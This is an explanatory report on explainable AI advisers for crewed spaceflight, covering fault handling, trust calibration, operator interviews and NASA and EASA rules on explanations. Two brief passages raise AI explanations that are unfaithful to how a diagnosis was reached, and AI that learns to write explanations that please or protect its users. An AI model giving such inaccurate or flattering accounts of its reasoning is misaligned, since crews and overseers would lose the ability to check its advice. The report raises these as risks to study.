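# Explainable AI for crewed missions and its effect on operator trust

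## Crewed missions, AI advice and what calibrated trust means

Explainable AI for crewed missions is software that advises a crew during a flight and explains its advice. The advice may concern a fault in the vehicle, the next step of a procedure, a route or a medical problem. Interest in such software has grown with plans to send people to Mars, where help from Earth will be slow or absent. Advocates of explanations mostly hope that crews who see the reasons for the advice will trust it as much as it deserves, and no more. Tests of this can easily mislead, because a crew can come to trust the software more without getting any better at telling good advice from bad.

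*Operational AI* means software that diagnoses, recommends or plans during a mission. It excludes software that engineers use to design a mission or analyse it afterwards. A few AI systems have already flown with crews, but most research on explanations has been done in laboratories, and some in analogs, which are ground facilities where a crew lives and works as if on a space mission.

### How mission control handles a fault

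Astronauts on the International Space Station do little of their own fault-finding. *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, by Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, divides the response to a fault into four stages, all led by people on the ground: detecting the fault, diagnosing it, choosing an intervention and carrying it out. Each day, more than 80 specialists sit at consoles and watch telemetry, the measurements the station sends down. The crew usually cannot see that data, and nobody expects them to monitor it. To diagnose a fault, engineers form a hypothesis, test it and revise it. They may ask the crew to check something or operate the station's equipment themselves without the crew noticing. During a repair, controllers follow along live and often read out the steps. *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues,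 adds that astronauts' training encourages them to follow procedures from the ground exactly.

Serious faults occur regularly on crewed missions. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, counted 362 anomalies on the crewed Apollo flights, of which 35 were significant, or about three a mission. For the space station, he gave an average of 1.7 incidents a year that needed urgent diagnosis and about 29 alarms a year of the class that requires immediate action by crew or ground. Counts of urgent station incidents vary by source. Vera's slides list 33, while McTigue and colleagues had found 18 between 2002 and 2019. At 1.7 a year, a three-year Mars mission would have about five such incidents. Buckland and colleagues put the rate at three to four a year for a new vehicle in its early phase.

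*Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) uses engineering records to reconstruct one such incident, which began on 11 December 2013. The pump for one of the station's two external cooling loops shut itself down because the loop got too cold, putting roughly half the station's equipment at risk of overheating. The controller responsible for cooling assessed the shutdown while colleagues worked out the effects on their own systems. Controllers told the crew to carry on as planned. Within minutes they had started a time-limited procedure to recover the pump, and other teams were deciding what to switch off. Half an hour in, they saw that the loop was still colder than it should have been after they had commanded a flow control valve to bypass the cooling entirely. Engineers then checked the valve's manufacturing and service history, which existed only on the ground.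 After several days of workarounds, astronauts replaced the pump module during a spacewalk.

### What the delay to Mars changes

A radio signal to a ship near Mars can take up to 20 minutes, so a question and its answer can take 40. NASA's *2025 Architecture Concept Review* treats delays and complete blackouts as unavoidable on crewed Mars missions. The crew will not be able to get supplies in transit or return home quickly. NASA's list of human spaceflight risks includes the resulting danger that a crew without today's ground support may fail to respond adequately to an unanticipated critical malfunction.

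Parisi and colleagues replayed the cooling fault on paper under these conditions. In the first half hour, four astronauts would have to sort through more than 30 alarms from several systems and work out what had failed. They would also have to discover for themselves that the valve had jammed open despite the command to close off the cooling. If they missed this, they might think the loop was safe and restart the pump while the loop carried fluid cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak. Mission control could not save them from this mistake, because controllers avoid "commanding in the blind", which means changing the state of a vehicle when their data about it are old. No crew has performed this timeline, and Parisi and colleagues call it optimistic because in it the crew gets everything right.

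An onboard adviser would watch the telemetry, flag departures from normal, propose causes, find the relevant procedure and help the crew choose a response. Vera lists what flight controllers weigh when they decide: how long before a fault takes effect, what the next worst outcome would be, whether several alarms share a cause, and which other cues would confirm the diagnosis. He also notes that written response procedures are "one failure deep", so they don't cover a second failure. A crew without controllers needs another source for these judgements, and an adviser probably could not supply them usefully without showing how it reached them.

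Researchers disagree about how much of mission control's work software can take over. In 2021, McTigue and colleagues ruled out "Mission Control in a box" and argued that AI could not reproduce the ground team's centuries of combined experience. AI has changed a great deal since then, but Vera's 2025 slides still describe the crew as the flexible problem solvers, with automation used wherever it is safe and the ground handling whatever is not urgent. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a more ambitious attempt for spacewalks, in which separate software agents take the roles of mission control's specialists, look up flight rules and run simulations. The group also built a test of more than 600 spacewalk tasks, on which models did well at retrieving procedures but much worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies. This pattern may not hold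 for newer models, but if it does, their advice would be least reliable in the situations where the crew most wants it.

### One life-support fault, from alarm to repair

The station's carbon dioxide scrubbers are a good example from life support. The US segment has two, each called a Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly. *Overview of International Space Station Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly On-Orbit Operations* records repeated trouble with their adsorbent beds, which capture the gas, and with the valves that direct air through them. One of the scrubbers shut down in 2009, when a record 13 people were on board. According to Space.com's *NASA Revives Air-Scrubbing System on Space Station*, engineers on Earth restarted it in a manual mode that needed extra flight controllers, then waited for a software patch.

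Suppose that a ship on its way to Mars carries a similar machine, and that it stops.

The crew must first know how long it has before carbon dioxide in the cabin passes the limit, which NASA (2023) gave as a one-hour average below 3 millimetres of mercury. Software can forecast this time from the size of the cabin and the number of people in it.

The adviser then recommends treating the fault as a stuck selector valve, though a dead blower or a faulty sensor might look much the same. According to *Carbon Dioxide Removal Assembly Software Product Improvements* (2004), particles that got past the bed seals on the station's machine gradually fouled the valves, and troubleshooting was difficult largely because the machine reported valve positions only at certain times. An adviser on a similar machine might therefore diagnose a stuck valve without a current reading of its position. The crew couldn't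 tell this from "Stuck valve, 85% confident". A *feature attribution*, a common type of explanation that scores how much each input contributed to an output, might show a high score for the pressure readings and almost nothing for valve position. Those scores would give an astronaut a reason to check the valve by hand.

This works only if the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what produced the output. Software can also generate a plausible explanation that cites pressure readings that had no part in the diagnosis, and it would look the same to the crew as a faithful one.

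The crew then has up to three options. It could run the machine by hand, as controllers did in 2009, but the extra hours would come out of the working day of four people. It could switch to a second unit, if there is one, but another failure would then leave it with none. Or it could open the machine and use a spare part that no supply ship will replace. The adviser's recommendation is more useful if it includes the time remaining and the next worst outcome under each option. During the repair, the adviser takes the place of the controller who reads out the steps. If the valve turns freely once the cover is off, the diagnosis was probably wrong, and a crew that knows the evidence behind it can start looking for the bad assumption. At the greatest distance, the first reply from Earth arrives about 40 minutes after the alarm, possibly with a different diagnosis.

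### Explanation, trust and reliance

An *explanation* is information on why the system gave a particular recommendation. *Transparency* is the wider display of what the system is doing and why, along with its predictions and its confidence level. In the scrubber example, the carbon dioxide forecast and the 85% are part of transparency, and the reasons for suspecting the valve are an explanation. A display can be highly transparent about the machine without explaining its advice.

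Most researchers in the field work from Lee and See's definition of *trust*, which is roughly the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is a behavior, namely whether the person follows the advice. An astronaut may distrust the adviser but follow it because carbon dioxide is rising and the crew has no better option, or may trust it and still check every valve.

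*Calibration* is the match between an operator's trust and the system's reliability. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers have no agreed definition of appropriate trust and persistently confuse it with appropriate reliance. One of the early studies in the review's history, by Bauhs and Cooke in 1994, defined trust calibration through reliance. Yet it found that information about an expert system helped people judge the system's reliability but did little to change their willingness to take its advice. Measuring only one of these effects would have given a misleading picture of whether the information helped.

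Crew members may also trust automation in general, a particular adviser, or a single recommendation. Some people trust automation of any kind more readily than others, which psychologists call dispositional trust. Crew members judge a particular adviser from their experience with it, but may judge a single recommendation differently. For example, a commander may think the adviser excellent on life support but doubt today's recommendation because she heard the valve move. Trust can therefore be calibrated overall, meaning that it fits the system's general record, or case by case, meaning that it rises for sound recommendations and falls for unsound ones. The behavioural counterpart of case-by-case calibration is *discrimination*, which means following right advice more often than wrong advice. *Overreliance* means following wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting right advice.

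### A hundred faults

In a hypothetical example, an assistant advises a crew on 100 faults and is right about 80 of them. The crew always finds the right answer after rejecting wrong advice, but never after rejecting right advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 70 (87.5%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
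| Gap between the two follow rates | 27.5 points | 7.5 points |
| All recommendations followed | 82 | 96 |
| Correct outcomes | 70 + 8 = 78 | 78 + 2 = 80 |

With explanations, the crew follows more advice and gets more faults right, and its members would presumably score higher on a trust questionnaire. But the crew has lost most of its ability to tell good advice from bad. It reaches 80 correct outcomes, the same number it would have reached by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

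The two extra correct outcomes also depend on the assistant being right 80% of the time and on all mistakes being equally serious. If the follow rates stayed the same but the assistant were right in only 60 cases of 100, as might happen with faults that its designers never foresaw, the crew would get 68.5 right on average without explanations and 62.5 with them. At these follow rates, explanations help only when the assistant is right more than 75% of the time. Explanations cut the number of good recommendations rejected from 10 to 2 but raised the number of bad ones followed from 12 to 18, so they do more harm than good if following a bad recommendation is more than a third worse than rejecting a good one. However, the table's assumption about rejected advice favors the crew without explanations. A crew that rejects a wrong diagnosis will often not find the right one, so discrimination is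 worth less than it appears in the table.

Measuring overall calibration would not have revealed the problem either. Before the explanations, the crew followed 82 recommendations from an assistant that was right 80 times. Those totals nearly match, but 12 of the 82 recommendations were wrong. A crew that followed 80 recommendations at random would match the assistant's reliability exactly and average 68 correct outcomes.

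### What the measures catch and miss

The usual questionnaire for trust in automation is the Jian scale, in which people rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7, some worded as trust and some as suspicion. Researchers normally give it out after a trial, so it misses changes in trust during the trial. It measures trust in the system as a whole, not in any single recommendation. Scores also don't map naturally onto reliability, so nobody can say whether 5.2 out of 7 is too much trust for an assistant that is right 80% of the time. A rise in the score is an improvement only for people who trusted the assistant too little to begin with.

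Most studies use the NASA Task Load Index to measure *workload*, the mental effort that a task demands. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance after the task, so the ratings can miss a short period of overload in an otherwise easy hour. The index does not separate the effort of reading an explanation from the effort of dealing with the fault. A low score is also ambiguous, because people who have stopped checking the advice have less to do.

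*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Some researchers measure it by asking people to rate their own awareness, but these ratings almost inevitably miss what people don't know they have overlooked. Others freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask factual questions. This is a better check, but it interrupts the task and relies on memory. With either method, a crew member might score well on the state of the cabin while knowing nothing about the AI adviser's weaknesses.

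Reliance counts measure calibrated trust more directly. The simplest is the share of recommendations that people follow, but as the example of the hundred faults shows, this share means little unless the researcher splits it by whether the advice was right. Even then it includes people who would have chosen the same answer on their own. In a stricter design, people answer without help, then see the advice and can revise their answer. The researcher can then count how often people who began with a wrong answer switch to right advice, and how often people who began with a right answer keep it despite wrong advice. These two counts are probably the best available measure of discrimination, but they require somebody to know the correct answer. Committing to a first answer may itself change how people treat the advice, and a crew with an alarm sounding would seldom stop to do it. The counts also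 don't show why people switched.

All of these measures either interrupt the work or wait until it is over. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) set out to solve this problem in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*. Twelve people, mostly young and with science or engineering backgrounds, worked with a simulated system that classified satellite data as showing troop movements or not. On each of four days, they worked with what they believed was a different system, which was right either 67% or 84% of the time. Every 45 seconds the task paused and they moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system, which gave 2,304 ratings in total. Sensors recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, electrical brain activity and blood oxygen in the brain. The researchers also used embedded measures, which are behaviours the task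 records anyway, such as how often a person reviewed a classification or disagreed with it.

A statistical procedure kept about 320 of 680 candidate features, and a linear model built on them predicted the ratings in trials that the researchers had held back. It accounted for 64% of the variation, with a typical error of 13% of the scale, which is respectable for something that changes within a minute. However, the held-back trials came from the same twelve people whose data was used to build the model, and its predictions were worse for people outside that data. They were also worse for people whose trust swung sharply, who are surely the ones a mission would most want to identify. The researchers acknowledge that no crew would wear six kinds of sensor for months. The behavioural signals are also ambiguous, because somebody who stops reviewing classifications may trust the system, or may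 be tired or busy with something else.

The study's "high explainability" system expressed its confidence in natural language, while its "low explainability" system used terse, robotic phrases. Neither condition tested whether giving reasons helps, so the study is less relevant to explanations than its terms suggest. The model estimates the trust a person would report on a slider for the system as a whole. About three new classifications appeared per rating, so even this fine-grained measure does not isolate trust in one recommendation. To learn whether the trust was deserved, a researcher would still have to compare it with how often the system was right.

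## What astronauts, flight controllers and pilots say they want explained

Interviews with operators support the assumption in the scrubber example that a crew would want to see the reasons behind a diagnosis, though less firmly than advocates of explanations tend to suggest. The studies are small, and only one includes astronauts. Most of the detail comes from aviation and from people who run telescopes or uncrewed spacecraft.

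### Astronauts and the people who support them

For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and 12 other spaceflight experts about voice assistants for missions to the Moon and Mars. The astronauts had spent a combined total of about 900 days in space. The other experts were engineers, instructors and scientists, some of whom train crews or support them from the ground. The interviews lasted about half an hour each and covered what an assistant must be able to do, where existing ones fall short and whether the answers depend on the mission. Several participants had worked with CIMON, an assistant that flew to the space station in 2018. None of the interview questions listed in the paper was about explanations.

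Participants repeatedly raised reliability. One engineer wanted an assistant that works ten times out of ten, and another said that everything his team had tried so far had worked very poorly. Participants also wanted brevity. An engineer expected astronauts to prefer quick instructions, and a scientist said that people in a life-threatening situation want precise answers. One astronaut wanted to change what his visor displays without asking mission control, because he might have no connection. He was talking about access to data and functions, not about overruling an AI's advice.

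Bensch and colleagues mention reasons, sources and confidence only in their paper's discussion. They write that participants stressed explainability, and add that astronauts could calibrate their trust better if they knew where a recommendation came from, how sure the assistant was and what reasoning it used. But they quote nobody saying so, and all their quotations from the three astronauts are about displays, maps and local control. Although their suggestion may well be right, it is weak evidence of what astronauts want and doesn't mean that 15 people asked for confidence scores.

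The interviews also suggest that how much crews want an assistant depends on the communication delay. One instructor said that a crew on a spacewalk outside the station would always rather talk to the person on the ground, whom they know and have trained with.

### Operators of telescopes and uncrewed spacecraft

Military operators asked for reasons more explicitly. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports on hour-long interviews about MACHINA, software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for the US Space Force. The text mentions eight interviewees, but the table lists seven. Three interviewees were testing the software for its developers, and most of the others were expected to use it later.

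Operators wanted to know where a schedule came from, which objectives shaped it, how confident the software was and what the schedule put at risk. One asked for a preview button that would play the schedule forward, because planned observations often fail for reasons users cannot see. A preview provides transparency rather than explanation, but it may be more useful than a list of reasons because operators can later compare it with what happened. In a user study in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021), spacecraft operators worked out what an autonomous spacecraft had been doing by comparing its predicted and actual behaviour.

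One of the military operators did not want the software to set priorities, and another wanted a person to approve each schedule before it ran. People may have information that the software lacks, such as news of a political event or a change in what the commander wants. Explanations would not remove that objection, but a good one would help an operator notice what the software had left out.

Fitzgerald and colleagues set out to study trust and chose to sort the operators' requests by components of trust, such as ability and integrity. The operators they quote mostly talk about how to get the work done.

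Planning a Mars rover's day is fairly similar to flight control. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people from the Curiosity and Perseverance missions about how scientists and engineers settle on a plan. Much of the work they describe consists of people explaining their reasons to each other, though the study did not ask what software should explain. One interviewee spoke of making sure that colleagues "understand the constraints and the intent of why we're doing things". The missions did not create some of the coordinating roles until months after operations began, when the need became obvious. Software that advises such a team would presumably have to state the constraints and trade-offs behind a recommendation, because people would need them to negotiate a plan.

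### Pilots

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots, for about an hour and a half each. The pilots wanted a system to explain its suggestions, especially unexpected ones. They raised trustworthiness less often than their other reservations, and were much more worried about software that cannot keep up with a changing situation and adds work at the worst moment. Explanations would not have improved the advice of a research prototype one pilot recalled, which was so bad at anticipating events that he would have thrown a human co-pilot like it off his flight deck.

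One of the pilots also said that when he reads instruments, he doesn't think about whether the hydraulic pressure is 260 or 280 bar, only whether it is in the green range. An explanation built on the same principle would point out only what is unusual about a case.

### Six reasons for wanting an explanation

The most systematic of these studies comes from air traffic control. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system detects a conflict between aircraft and proposes a new heading for one and a new altitude for another. The researchers then went through 11 goals a controller might have at that point, such as making sure the advice is safe or writing a report, and asked whether each would call for an explanation.

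Their answers and the other interviews suggest six reasons that would apply to a crew. The table illustrates each one with the stuck scrubber valve.

| Reason | What the crew might ask | Does it concern trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking advice before an irreversible act | What can we confirm before we use our only spare? | Yes, in this recommendation |
| Spotting a sensor fault | Would the diagnosis change if the pressure sensor were wrong? | Yes, in this recommendation |
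| Learning the system | Why did similar readings point to the blower last month? | Yes, in the adviser |
| Agreeing within the crew | What do we tell the crew member who suspects the blower? | Only indirectly |
| Reporting to the ground | What did the adviser base its diagnosis on when we acted? | No |
| Answering for the decision | What justified opening the machine? | No |

The controllers tended to rank safety as the most important of the 11 goals, although with eight people the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. They wanted unsafe advice explained partly so that it would not happen again. Researchers emphasize irreversible actions more than operators do. *Space AI* (2025), for example, argues that a crew must be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning and that people should make irreversible decisions. One of Zhang and colleagues' pilots went further and wanted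 to be involved before the aircraft did anything automatically.

The evidence that operators want explanations to help them spot sensor faults is less direct. The pilots monitor their instruments partly because a failed sensor can hide a problem, though they seemed to think this was rare. A telescope operator warned that the current system would make an error if two objects changed places between observations. Neither study quotes anyone who wanted an explanation to help catch such errors, perhaps only because nobody asked.

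Six of the eight controllers wanted explanations to help them learn from the AI, and six wanted to know why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Two said that these explanations would matter more after live operations than during them. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), which tested a cockpit guidance system based on a language model, reports similar views. Two professional Black Hawk pilots said in interviews that experienced colleagues would not use the system in regular operations, but they saw a lot of potential in it for training novices. On a Mars mission, a crew could do some of this learning before launch and some during the quiet months of the voyage.

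The most common reasons for wanting explanations had little to do with following advice. All eight controllers wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor, but they ranked these two goals the least important of the 11. Some thought these tasks were a job for managers and had no effect on live traffic. A crew would probably rank reporting higher, because the ground team would use the report to decide what to advise next.

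Two controllers also liked the idea that the AI could write a report in a way that protected them. This shows that the reasons for wanting an explanation can conflict. Somebody who has to answer for a decision wants an explanation that defends it well, and an explanation can do that without accurately reflecting how the AI reached its advice. A system that learned to please its users in this way would be worse at helping them check its advice.

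Fennedy and colleagues also asked about trust directly, using a case in which the controller doubts the advice because the system is new. Five of the eight said they would not need an explanation, and one of them argued that people who distrust a system will be just as sceptical of its explanations. Two wanted the option of asking for an explanation, and only one wanted an explanation in order to become comfortable with the system.

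The sceptical controller's doubt is reasonable, since the explanation comes from the same source as the advice. The objection is much weaker when the explanation mentions something people can check for themselves, such as the position of a valve. Fennedy and colleagues still say that explanations build trust, alongside a record of reliable performance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports a similar conclusion from the German Aerospace Center's LOKI project, that aviation professionals come to trust such systems gradually, helped by training, step-by-step introduction and clear explanations.

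### Explanations that nobody opens

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues found in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021) that people who say they value explanations may not read them. They studied seven health care professionals, not aerospace operators. In a simulated pandemic with too few hospital beds, each participant first assigned care to 16 patients without help, then worked with a software agent in three arrangements. The agent gave advice in the first, divided the patients between itself and the participant in the second, and made every decision while the participant watched in the third. Throughout, it offered explanations that included how confident it was and which facts about a patient had counted most.

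The experts said they used these explanations only occasionally, mainly because of time pressure. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing three other patients. Afterwards, all of them called explanations useful. They most often opened one because they disagreed with the agent. However, of the five experts who read explanations when the agent made all the decisions, two did so only when they disagreed, and the other three said they were generally curious.

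Time pressure may not be the only reason the experts skipped the explanations. When the agent's advice differed from their own opinion, many of them took it as a sign to change their decision. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors generally decide, and one said that this let him disregard the explanations altogether. In fact, the researchers had built the advice from the answers of ten non-experts. One sentence saying where the advice came from might have helped the experts more than the explanations they skipped.

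Van der Waa and colleagues suggest time pressure and excessive trust as reasons the experts read so little. Shorter explanations would help if the experts are too busy to read, but probably not if they see no need to.

The controllers' suggestions included a "Why?" button, a few keywords during live operations and fuller explanations for later review. The button helps only if operators use it, and seven of the eight controllers saw no need for an explanation when they already agreed with the AI. The eighth wanted one only on request. If an astronaut and the AI both blamed a valve because they had relied on the same faulty sensor, the astronaut would have little reason to open the explanation that could expose the mistake.

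How far the triage results apply to a spacecraft depends on the fault. A crew with hours before carbon dioxide passes the limit has time to read an explanation, but one sorting through more than 30 alarms in half an hour, as in the replayed cooling failure, is in much the same position as the experts in the simulation.

### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews can show which questions operators have and how they want them answered. Designers might not guess, for instance, that controllers would settle for "Aircraft A heading" and a number instead of a full sentence. Interviews also show what operators are likely to accept. All four pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study would resist a cockpit system that could overrule the captain, however good its explanations were.

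Neither study shows whether explanations improve decisions. The controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study were predicting what they would want in an imagined situation. The health care professionals did make decisions, and judged them consistent with their own values and the guidelines, but the agent offered explanations in every round, so the study couldn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the agent. That requires comparing decisions made with and without explanations, as some experiments with pilots and controllers have done. Bensch and colleagues plan a similar comparison for spaceflight, in which experts would carry out simulated moonwalks with an assistant that either gives or omits confidence scores.

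## What spaceflight and aviation rules require

NASA requires advisory software to give crews the reasons for its advice. The requirement, a single sentence from 2023, includes no test of whether those reasons help. Most of NASA's other rules on automation concern what a crew can see and control. Europe's aviation regulator has addressed explanations in much more detail, but mostly in guidance and proposals that are not yet binding.

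### NASA's sentence on explanations

In July 2026, NASA approved Revision F of its human factors standard for spacecraft, NASA-STD-3001 Volume 2 (NASA, 2026). Requirement V2 10170, "Decision Aid Clarity", reads: "Decision aid systems shall provide explanations and rationales, and consequences of potential actions."

The NASA standard marks each requirement with the word "shall" and follows it with a rationale, which is guidance. Calibrated trust appears only in the rationales. According to the rationale for V2 10170, operators need to understand why a system recommends an action and what the action would lead to, so that they can make an informed decision without much disruption to their task. NASA describes this understanding as key to situation awareness and to calibrating trust. It therefore shares the advocates' belief that explanations calibrate trust, but it requires developers only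 to provide the explanations.

An appendix on display design repeats the requirement in slightly broader terms. Under item F.6.2(g), automated systems that make decisions, as well as those that recommend them, must give an explanation with the rationale. In this appendix, "must" means that a program has to implement and verify the item, though it can adapt the wording.

Neither passage defines "explanation". In the scrubber example, "Stuck valve, 85% confident" would fail because it gives no rationale. "Stuck valve: the pressure readings match a stuck valve" would probably pass, although it omits that the software has no current reading of the valve's position. It would probably pass even if the pressure readings had played no part in the diagnosis, since neither passage requires an explanation to be faithful to how the software reached its diagnosis.

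Other items in the appendix partly fill the gap. Displays must show when data are stale, and operators must be able to check the information and configurations that an automated system used. With these two features, an astronaut could find out that the valve reading was old if she thought to look. However, another item says designers should show only the information needed for a task or decision. A designer could cite it as a reason to leave the age of the valve reading off the main display.

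Information from an automated system must also avoid anthropomorphic phrasing, so an adviser could presumably say "Valve fault most likely" but not "I'm fairly sure it's the valve." This is awkward for conversational assistants, which usually refer to themselves as "I". Operators must get a message about the consequences whenever they try to override an automated system or shut it down, but they have to confirm a recommendation they accept only if the action is irreversible or critical to safety or the mission. For routine actions, overriding the software can therefore take more effort than following it, which may encourage a little overreliance.

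### Status, limits and control

V2 10170 is one of 14 requirements in the standard's section on automated and robotic systems. Another, V2 10161, requires transparency rather than explanation. The system must show its state, health, configuration and projected future state, including any expected drop in performance. One example is a battery's remaining power set against the distance still to travel, with an assessment of the projection's uncertainty. For the scrubber, this would mean a carbon dioxide forecast with a margin of error.

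The rationale for V2 10161 covers calibration more fully than the one for explanations. It states that operators should know when they can rely on the automation, when they need to watch it more closely and when they should not use it at all. They are meant to judge this from the system's health and projected state. That may work for a robot arm with a failing motor, but it works less well for a diagnostic model, which can be wrong about an unfamiliar fault even when its software is running perfectly.

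V2 10171 requires a decision aid to notify the operator when a problem is beyond its capability. This could help a crew more than any explanation, because it would remove some of the wrong recommendations before anyone had to judge them. The requirement is hard to meet, though, since the software has to recognise a kind of fault that its designers did not foresee. According to the rationale, a crew that has been notified could supply missing information or try something else, such as calling the ground, which would be slow near Mars.

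Several other requirements bear on how a crew would use advice:

- V2 10169 lets the operator decide when to use a decision aid and which kind of aid to use. A crew could therefore work out its own diagnosis first and consult the adviser afterwards, as people do in the stricter experiments on reliance.
- V2 10168 requires that operators can safely take over when automation fails. Its rationale adds that the system's information should let them collect evidence that confirms or excludes a cause. For the stuck valve, this might be an instruction to turn it by hand.
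- V2 10163 requires systems to record performance data for both the crew and the ground, which would help with the reporting and learning that air traffic controllers wanted explanations for.
- V2 10164 requires a clear indication of whether the person or the system is supposed to act. NASA notes that spaceflight has had close calls because an operator delayed an action.
- V2 10165 gives the operator the ability to override automation and shut it down safely.

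None of the 14 requirements mentions AI or machine learning. They apply to any automated system or decision aid, so they would cover a language model as well as a program built from fixed rules, and nobody can avoid them by arguing about what counts as AI. But they also presuppose that any system can supply an explanation on demand, which is much more plausible for a fixed set of rules than for a large neural network.

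NASA also ranks its requirements in five levels by how much a mission depends on them, from the basic structure of a vehicle to features that only improve performance. The first four levels are mandatory for *human rating*, the process by which NASA certifies that a space system can safely carry people. The explanation requirement is in the third level, along with the requirements on system status, override and the limits of decision aids. Four of the 14 automation requirements do not appear in the mandatory levels: notice of mode changes, recorded data, the division of tasks, and the operator's choice of when to use a decision aid. It is strange to treat explanations as more essential than notice of mode changes, given that pilots' confusion about modes has contributed to aircraft accidents.

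### Human rating and independence from Earth

Two other NASA documents set the technical requirements for human rating. NASA-STD-8719.29 (NASA, 2023) contains requirements moved unchanged from an older procedural document. Its cover gives an approval date of 12 December 2023, but its pages still carry draft markings. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (HEOMD-003; Bayt, 2024) lists similar requirements for missions beyond low Earth orbit. HEOMD-003, whose Revision B took effect in May 2024, does not govern the Orion capsule, the Space Launch System rocket or their ground systems, which fall under the older procedural document.

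The table shows where each document deals with the main subjects.

| Subject | NASA-STD-3001 Vol. 2 | NASA-STD-8719.29 | HEOMD-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults and system health | V2 10161 | 4.3.6, 4.3.8 | 5.2.7, 5.2.9 |
| Monitoring and control by the crew | V2 10166, V2 10167 | 4.4.1 | 5.3.1 |
| Override of automation | V2 10165 | 4.4.2 | 5.3.2 |
| Independence from Earth | Not in the automation section | 4.3.9 | 5.2.10 |
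| Reasons for a recommendation | V2 10170, F.6.2(g) | None | None of its own |

Both human-rating documents require the vehicle to detect and announce faults that affect critical systems. Bayt adds that the announcement must reach the crew wherever they are, with timing that matches how soon the fault will take effect. Both documents also require health and status data that can be used to resolve anomalies during the mission. A crew could have all of this and still have no explanation of how the alarms are connected, as in the replayed cooling failure.

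The requirements on control are stronger. A crew must be able to override high-level automation, such as an automatic abort or a change of configuration, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. The crew must also be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, except in phases such as the early part of a launch, when manual control would gain nothing. NASA rules out steering designs that only let the crew pick from choices offered by the automated guidance. There is no such rule for diagnosis, so an adviser could offer a crew three possible causes of a fault and no way to enter a fourth.

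In these documents, *autonomous* means independent of Earth, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. Functions whose loss would kill the crew must work without communication with the ground. Bayt allows an exception for slow-acting hazards when a return vehicle is present, because the crew can leave. A crew halfway to Mars could not use this exception in the way a crew near the Moon could. If software had to diagnose a scrubber fault in time to keep the crew alive, it probably should not depend on a link to Earth, and neither should whatever produces its explanations.

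NASA's reasoning about backup software also applies to AI explanations, although it was not written for them. Bayt warns that identical software running on several computers can fail on all of them at once under a condition its developers did not expect. The preferred remedy is a backup that works differently. By that standard, an explanation from the same model that made the diagnosis is not an independent check.

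### When the explanation requirement applies

HEOMD-003 does not itself require reasons, but it incorporates the human factors standard's requirement for them. Bayt lists that standard as a "Type 2" document, which means a program can either adopt it or propose an alternative that fully meets its intent. NASA's technical authorities, the officials who oversee safety independently of a program's managers, must approve any alternative. A program could thus replace V2 10170 with a more precise requirement of its own, and would have good reason to.

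A program follows the revision in force when it first sets its system requirements, and must agree with the technical authorities on whether anything newer applies. In September 2023, NASA added all 14 automation requirements in Revision D. Programs that set their requirements earlier may therefore have no duty to explain recommendations unless a later decision requires it.

Revision F's history log mentions editorial changes throughout the document but lists no material change to the automation section, so the explanation requirement is in substance the one from 2023. The log does list new material on Martian dust and changes to requirements on subjects such as air, radiation and maintenance. The entries closest to automation cover three requirements on how crews enable, inhibit and suppress alerts.

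Companies that build spacecraft for NASA have to follow the standard only where their contracts require it. Programs can also tailor it to factors such as the mission's length, its destination and how long medical help would take to arrive. If a program doesn't meet a requirement, the technical authorities assess the added risk to the crew.

The automation requirements have one general exception, for hazards that would take effect too quickly for a person to intervene successfully. For example, the human-rating standard requires the vehicle to start a launch abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail, because nobody would have time to consider a recommendation. The exception does not cover the stuck scrubber valve or the cooling failure, since the crew would have time to act.

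### Europe's guidance for pilots and controllers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to define what makes a good explanation, mainly in a concept paper on machine learning whose Issue 02 came out in March 2024. Companies can use the paper to prepare for approval of an AI system, but it creates no obligations.

EASA sorts systems by how they divide the work with people. Level 1 systems help a person gather and analyse information (1A) or make decisions (1B). Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. At 2A they cooperate on tasks under the person's direction, and at 2B they collaborate, which can include negotiating over how to solve a problem. Level 3 covers advanced automation, and Issue 02 gives no detailed guidance for it. The scrubber adviser would be at Level 1B. If it could argue with the crew about the diagnosis and take over some of the repair, it would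 be closer to 2B.

The paper also separates two kinds of explainability that NASA's sentence combines. The first is for people such as developers, certification staff and accident investigators, who need to understand how a model behaves before approval or after an incident. The second, *operational explainability*, is for the pilot or controller who has to act on a particular output. An engineer can spend a week studying feature attribution scores, while a pilot may have a few seconds and want to know only which reading is abnormal.

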